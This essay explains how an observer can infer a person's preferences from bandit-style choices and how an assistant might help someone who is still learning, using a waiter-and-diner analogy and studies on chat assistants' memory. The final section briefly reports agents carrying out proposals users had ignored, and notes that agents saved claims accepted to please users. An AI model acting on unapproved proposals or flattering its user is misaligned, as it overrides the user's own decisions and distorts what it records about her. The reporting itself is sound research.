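Searches of computer science preprints turn up no study that applies any of these methods to people's choices in a bandit experiment, though psychology journals may contain one. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that the inverse problem has received much less attention than the design of bandit algorithms. Such a test would be easy to set up, since laboratories have years of records in which they know every payoff. Researchers could hide the payoffs, estimate them from the choices, and compare the estimates with the real values.

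*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021), the closest application, uses American records of liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. Whenever an organ became available, someone had to choose a patient from the waiting list. The model describes each possible match by eight features, such as the patient's age and blood test results, and assumes that the decision-maker gives each feature a weight that changes over time. The observer sees the matches but never the decision-maker's assessment of how they turned out.

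Before studying real decisions, Hüyük and colleagues tested their methods on simulated decision-makers choosing among real patients. They based the true weights on how long transplant patients survived. One of the methods assumes that the decision-maker updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The table compares this method's error in recovering the true weights with the error of a standard method, which assumes she knows the weights from the start. Giving every feature the same weight produces an error of 0.477.

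| Simulated decision-maker | Observer assumes fixed knowledge | Observer models learning |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.149 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.258 | 0.148 |
| Learns but never explores on purpose | 0.266 | 0.141 |
| Knows nothing, then suddenly everything | 0.237 | 0.161 |
| Improves at a steady rate | 0.266 | 0.225 |
| Improves, then gets worse | 0.251 | 0.246 |

Modelling learning gave the lower error in every row, but it helped very little when the decision-maker improved and then got worse, which is not how a Bayesian learner behaves. The gains in the first three rows look large but are uncertain, because each figure averages only five runs and the standard errors for the fixed-knowledge method are between 0.11 and 0.18. The third row also shows that values can be inferred without deliberate exploration, since that decision-maker reveals hers by learning from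 whatever she happens to choose.

Hüyük and colleagues also tried dividing the record into stretches and treating knowledge as fixed within each one. This recovered the decision-maker's beliefs at each moment less accurately than treating her knowledge as fixed throughout. With the Thompson sampler, dividing the record into ten stretches raised the error from 0.21 to 0.41, because each stretch had too little data. A waiter who analysed each week of the diner's stay separately would have the same problem.

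For the real transplants, they used a more flexible method, which assumes only that the weights change smoothly. Two blood measurements, one of clotting and one of kidney function, were among the least important features in 2000. Their weights rose over the following years, fell somewhat towards the end of the decade and rose again from 2015. These changes fit the history of transplant policy, although the method was not given the dates of any policy changes. In 2002 the United States introduced a score for the severity of liver disease that relies heavily on both measurements. Exceptions to the score then became more common, until a cap limited them in 2015.

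This shows that an observer can detect real changes in how people choose without seeing their rewards. It is weaker evidence that the observer can tell what they believe or value, because the flexible method does not model learning from outcomes or estimate the true weights. Hüyük and colleagues say they do not claim to identify anyone's real intentions. The policy dates suggest why that caution is needed, since a doctor who thought the same about her patients in 2001 and 2003 would still have chosen differently once the new score set their priority.

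## Assisting someone who is still learning what they like

A waiter who only takes notes can misread the diner's tastes without harming her. Once he uses the notes to choose her meals, his mistakes affect both what she eats and what she learns, because she can learn only about the dishes he serves her.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models this problem as a series of rounds. In each round, the person proposes an option based on what she has tried so far and how much she enjoyed it. The assistant sees her proposal and plays either that option or another one. She then sees which option he played and receives its reward. He never sees the reward, so he has to reduce her regret using only her proposals and the options he has played.

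The assistant could always bring what she asks for, so she need not be worse off than if she chose alone. It is less obvious how he could do better than that, since only she can taste the food.

### Bringing her usual order

Suppose first that the diner knows the menu and names her best dish more often than any other, with occasional slips. The waiter can bring whichever dish she has named most often so far. If she names the best dish with probability f₁ and a worse one with probability f₂, then the expected number of dinners at which he wrongly brings the worse one is at most

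1 / (√f₁ − √f₂)²

For a diner who names the better dish 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent, the limit is 5 dinners. At 60 and 40 per cent it is about 50. The limit holds however long she stays, because the chance that the worse dish has been named more often shrinks exponentially with the number of dinners, and the sum of those chances is finite. Someone who has to learn the payoffs from scratch cannot match this, because for some sets of payoffs her regret keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices.

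Now suppose she is a greedy learner, who always names the dish with the highest average so far. She knows that the chicken gives her 60 points every time. The curry gives her 100 points on seven evenings in ten and nothing on the other three, when the kitchen burns it, so it averages 10 points more than the chicken. She doesn't know any of this about the curry, and she starts by trying it. If the count is tied, the waiter brings the dish she has just named.

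| Dinner | She names | Times named, curry–chicken | He brings | Her points | Her average for the curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curry | 1–0 | Curry | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Curry | 2–0 | Curry | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | Chicken | 2–1 | Curry | 0 | 33 |
| 4 | Chicken | 2–2 | Chicken | 60 | 33 |
| 5 | Chicken | 2–3 | Chicken | 60 | 33 |

From the fourth dinner on, she eats only chicken, which teaches her nothing about the curry. Her average for the curry stays at 33, so she keeps naming chicken and its lead in the count grows. The proof in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* follows the same steps. Once the person and the assistant both choose the familiar option in the same round, they choose it forever, and this happens with positive probability when the other option is better. In this example, it happens at the second dinner whenever the first curry is burnt, which is three times in ten, so her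 long-run average loss is at least 3 points a dinner.

The waiter did not cause this, since she would have given up the curry one dinner sooner if she had eaten alone. His slowness gave it another chance, but his rule, which works for someone who knows what she likes, can fail permanently for a greedy learner.

He can fix the problem by sometimes bringing a dish she hasn't asked for. Suppose he brings curry at dinners 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and her most-named dish at the others. The number of curries grows without limit, so her average for it approaches 70 and she eventually names it every time. Meanwhile, these scheduled curries become a smaller and smaller share of all dinners, approaching zero. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* proves that such a schedule works for anyone who names the dish with the highest average more often than the others. It may take a long time, though. If she has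 named chicken 50 more times than curry before she changes her mind, she must name curry 50 more times before the two counts are equal.

### A learner who reveals her last reward

Suppose that every dinner is either good or bad, and that the diner follows win-stay-lose-shift. If she enjoyed last night's dish, she names it again, and if not, she names another. If chicken is good 80 per cent of the time and curry half the time, then without help she would never settle on one dish, and would go on eating curry at 29 per cent of her dinners.

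She is still the easiest learner to help. If the waiter brought chicken last night, she names chicken again tonight if it was good and something else if it was bad. He therefore learns every reward one day late, and can treat her proposals as ratings of the previous meal instead of orders. This lets him follow the best bandit strategy he knows, and together they do as well as the best possible learner who sees the rewards directly.

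A diner who named chicken after every good dinner and curry after every bad one, whatever she had eaten, would help the waiter just as much. But a sensible learner who has had twenty good plates of chicken will name chicken again after a bad one, so the waiter won't learn that it was bad. She can therefore be harder to assist than the first diner, even though she chooses better alone.

The same paper puts a lower limit on how much her proposals must reveal. If there are N options and the assistant picks a wrong one with probability f, her proposals must carry at least

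(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. With 16 dishes and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 2.6 bits. With two dishes the formula gives less than zero, so it sets no limit at all. In simulations of a dozen kinds of learner, those whose first five proposals carried more information had less regret when assisted (r = −0.82).

People's choices probably reveal much less than a win-stay-lose-shift learner's. Paunov and colleagues' participants did react to their last payoff, but expected reward predicted their choices far better. The strategy also works only because the waiter can overrule her. If she serves herself every other night, she misses a good dinner each time she switches away from a good dish.

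### Assistants with the wrong model

To find out how much an assistant needs to know about the person's strategy, the same paper simulated five kinds of learner. Each learner chose 50 times among four options that paid 1 point or nothing. The paper trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner, and another to assist someone who already knows the best option but occasionally picks another by mistake. It then paired every assistant with every learner. The table gives the change in total points compared with no assistance.

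| Learner | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes a mostly greedy learner | Assistant assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper confidence bound with noise | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

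The assistant built for an informed person left four of the five learners worse off than they would have been alone. Assistants built for some kind of learner were usually better, but in 11 of the 20 pairings where the assistant was built for the wrong kind, the learner still lost points. The assistant trained on the near-optimal learner slightly harmed even that learner, which the researchers attributed to imperfect training.

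In another version, the assistant decided at each turn whether to choose an option itself or let the person choose. The trained assistant began by playing all the options about equally, which gave the person a fair idea of each. Then it let her choose for a while, and finally it took over and played what she seemed to like. An assistant trained to help someone who already knew what she liked skipped the first stage.

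Chan and colleagues studied what happens when an observer has the wrong model of a bias other than learning. They found that treating a bias as noise harms inference, but also that an observer with the right model can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In their driving simulation, a driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whatever she cares about, so the observer learns nothing about her preferences from the merge. A short-sighted driver goes off the road to overtake if she cares a lot about speed, and otherwise merges. There were four possibilities for what the driver cared about. After watching the far-sighted driver, the observer typically gave the true one a probability of 25 per cent, no better than a guess, compared with 50 per cent after watching the most short-sighted driver.

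In 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, seven of the eight biases tested were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. This comparison favors the biases because it uses the most informative strength of each, and nobody can choose how biased a person is. Wrongly modeling every bias as noise hurt the observer much more than facing one bias rather than another.

Both papers are early results about simulated people, and their best outcomes require an assistant or observer who already knows how the person chooses. Later work has extended the theory more than it has tested it. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a risk-averse person with an assistant. The assistant knew the exact form of her bias and could see which kind of reward she received, but not how much she valued it.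 When the riskier option was better, assistance raised her average return from 82.0 to 84.1, compared with 100.4 for an unbiased learner, though the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.058). When the safer option was better, her bias helped her, and correcting it lowered her return.

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a recommender that observes whether a user accepts each suggestion, but not the reward she gets from it. The user learns from the suggestions she accepts and rejects only those that look clearly worse than others. The recommender can still find her best option, but slowly. Cutting its chance of error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent takes about ten times as many interactions, compared with about twice as many if it could observe her rewards.

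### Chat assistants that keep notes

Many chat assistants built on language models store notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. A user who asks for a vegan recipe out of curiosity could therefore get vegan recipes for months. A non-exhaustive search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that directly tests whether assistants record an exploratory request as a lasting taste, but several studies test related mistakes.

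*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) is the closest study. Each of its 70 test items describes something that came up in a conversation and a later situation in which it might matter. For example, a user asks for one citation style "for this report" and later starts an unrelated report. The model must decide whether to store the information permanently, use it only in its original context, check an outside source, or ask the user. Independent annotators judged that 18 items should be stored permanently. The table shows how many of the other 52 each model wrongly chose to store.

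| Model | Given definitions only | Given rules for deciding | Asked to call a memory tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 12 | 5 | 34 |

The errors in the last column matter most in practice, because a working assistant calls tools rather than labelling its options. Three of the four models wrongly stored more items there than when they had only definitions. Qwen wrongly stored fewer, but it also failed to store 15 of the 18 items it should have kept. The tool prompt differed in wording and left out the rules, so the tools themselves may not be the cause. The items are few, and many concern facts or policies rather than tastes.

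A one-off request is also easier to recognise than an exploratory one. Someone who adds "for this report" limits the request to that report, but a diner who says "the curry, please" uses the same words whether she is curious about the dish or loves it.

Even when users hint that a preference is temporary, the assistant's notes may omit the hint. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model's note changed the first to "works" and left the second unchanged, and the opposite never happened. One released memory system, mem0, dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes. These were facts about jobs, homes and possessions, but "I'm eating vegan for now" seems just as likely to lose its "for now".

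Assistants can also make the opposite mistake and keep acting on an old taste while the user explores. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe a user with a taste for savoury dishes who starts talking about trying the bakeries near her, and in the end reports that she now likes a sweet one. They generated such conversations for 250 invented users and tested eight models. When the evidence about a preference had become uncertain, 59 per cent of replies mainly acted on the old preference. Human judges favoured that approach in only 8.5 per cent of such cases.

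The models could usually recognise a suitable reply, picking one from four options 82 per cent of the time, but only 37 per cent of the replies they wrote themselves were suitable. Training narrowed this gap, but instructions in the prompt did not reliably close it. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which agents kept recommending non-fiction to a user who had switched to novels.

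### What the assistant should do about a new order

How much a misreading costs depends on how long the assistant acts on it. Suppose the diner orders curry for the first time, and the waiter thinks it equally likely that she now prefers it or is only trying it. If she is only trying it, she still likes chicken 10 points more. Suppose he writes down curry as her favourite and brings it for n dinners before anyone corrects him. The expected loss is

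½ · 10 · n = 5n

A question that would settle the matter but make her evening 8 points worse isn't worth asking for one dinner, but it is for two or more. Li and colleagues make a similar judgement in their answer key, where they choose the weaker commitment when in doubt, though they assume the downsides rather than measure them. The least burdensome default is to bring the curry tonight and note only that she ordered it once.

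**Waiting** for more orders does her no harm as long as he keeps bringing what she asks for, and her later orders are better evidence because her curiosity fades. But he gives her no help during her first days, when she knows least. Waiting also fails with the greedy diner, who had settled on the wrong dish by her fourth dinner and would look more certain every week. Some users don't settle down at all. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that Bing Copilot users pursued 10 to 30 per cent fewer distinct kinds of request over time, but less active users in another set of chat logs, WildChat, pursued more.

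Many people say they want to be **asked**. When a preference was uncertain, Dey and colleagues' judges chose replies that asked for information or checked the old preference 55 per cent of the time. The waiter's choice of question matters, because "Do you like the curry?" can only reveal the diner's value estimate. "Are you just trying it?" is closer to what he needs, and a commitment question would test the answer. Too many questions are a nuisance, and *Vision* (2026) suggests letting users limit or postpone them. It also points out that some people have no fixed preference between two options, so further questions will never produce a stable answer. Current models often fail to ask. Of the 12 items in Li and colleagues' test that called for a question, both Claude models recognised 6 when given only definitions, and Qwen recognised none.

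**Keeping track of uncertainty** avoids interrupting her. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write notes that state a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether it still holds. If she orders oat milk for one delivery, the note can record that the choice applies only to that delivery. The system did better than other memory systems on two benchmarks, but neither result measures exploratory requests separately. A note can mark a preference as active, replaced or withdrawn, but none of these labels fits a dish that someone is only trying out. Adding an estimate of her curiosity would require a model of how she learns, and the results from simulated assistants show that a wrong model can be worse than no help.

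Keeping a doubtful note out of memory is probably easier than removing it later. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested this with claims that an agent had accepted to please its user. A firm instruction not to save them cut the share saved from 22.8 to 14.2 per cent in one system, and reduced later errors about as much as two turns of editing the memory afterwards. But most of the claims that would have been saved without the instruction were still saved, so an instruction alone is a weak safeguard.

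**Offering alternatives** is the only one of these responses that can help a diner who has stopped exploring too soon, but it can also give her some worse dinners. On the schedule described earlier, the waiter brings four unrequested curries in 28 nights. If the curry is 10 points worse than the chicken, she loses 40 points. If the curry is 10 points better and she has settled on chicken from the fourth dinner, she loses 250 points when the waiter does nothing. Four curries may not be enough to change her mind, though.

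The evidence on when to offer unfamiliar options is mixed. The simulated assistants explored at the start, when the person had most time to use what she learned. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) tested a recommender that can add less familiar items to its lists. Lists with these items won 61 to 73 per cent of comparisons for users with long histories, but lists without them won 52 to 62 per cent for users with short histories. The judges were language models rather than people, and their judgments of appeal didn't account for what the user would learn. The recommender also had little information for choosing alternatives for newcomers, so small, cheap samples suit them better than whole dinners.

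An assistant that makes suggestions must also remember that they were its own. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested agents on proposals that a user had either accepted or ignored, such as a proposal to decline all future sales pitches without consulting her. The best combination of model and memory system handled both cases correctly only 23 per cent of the time. One agent carried out 26 per cent of the ignored proposals, and 53 per cent when the researchers also showed it the text of the proposals. If the waiter brings the diner a spoonful of soup and she says nothing about it, his note should record that he offered it. Otherwise, the next waiter may think the soup is her usual order and bring her a bowl.
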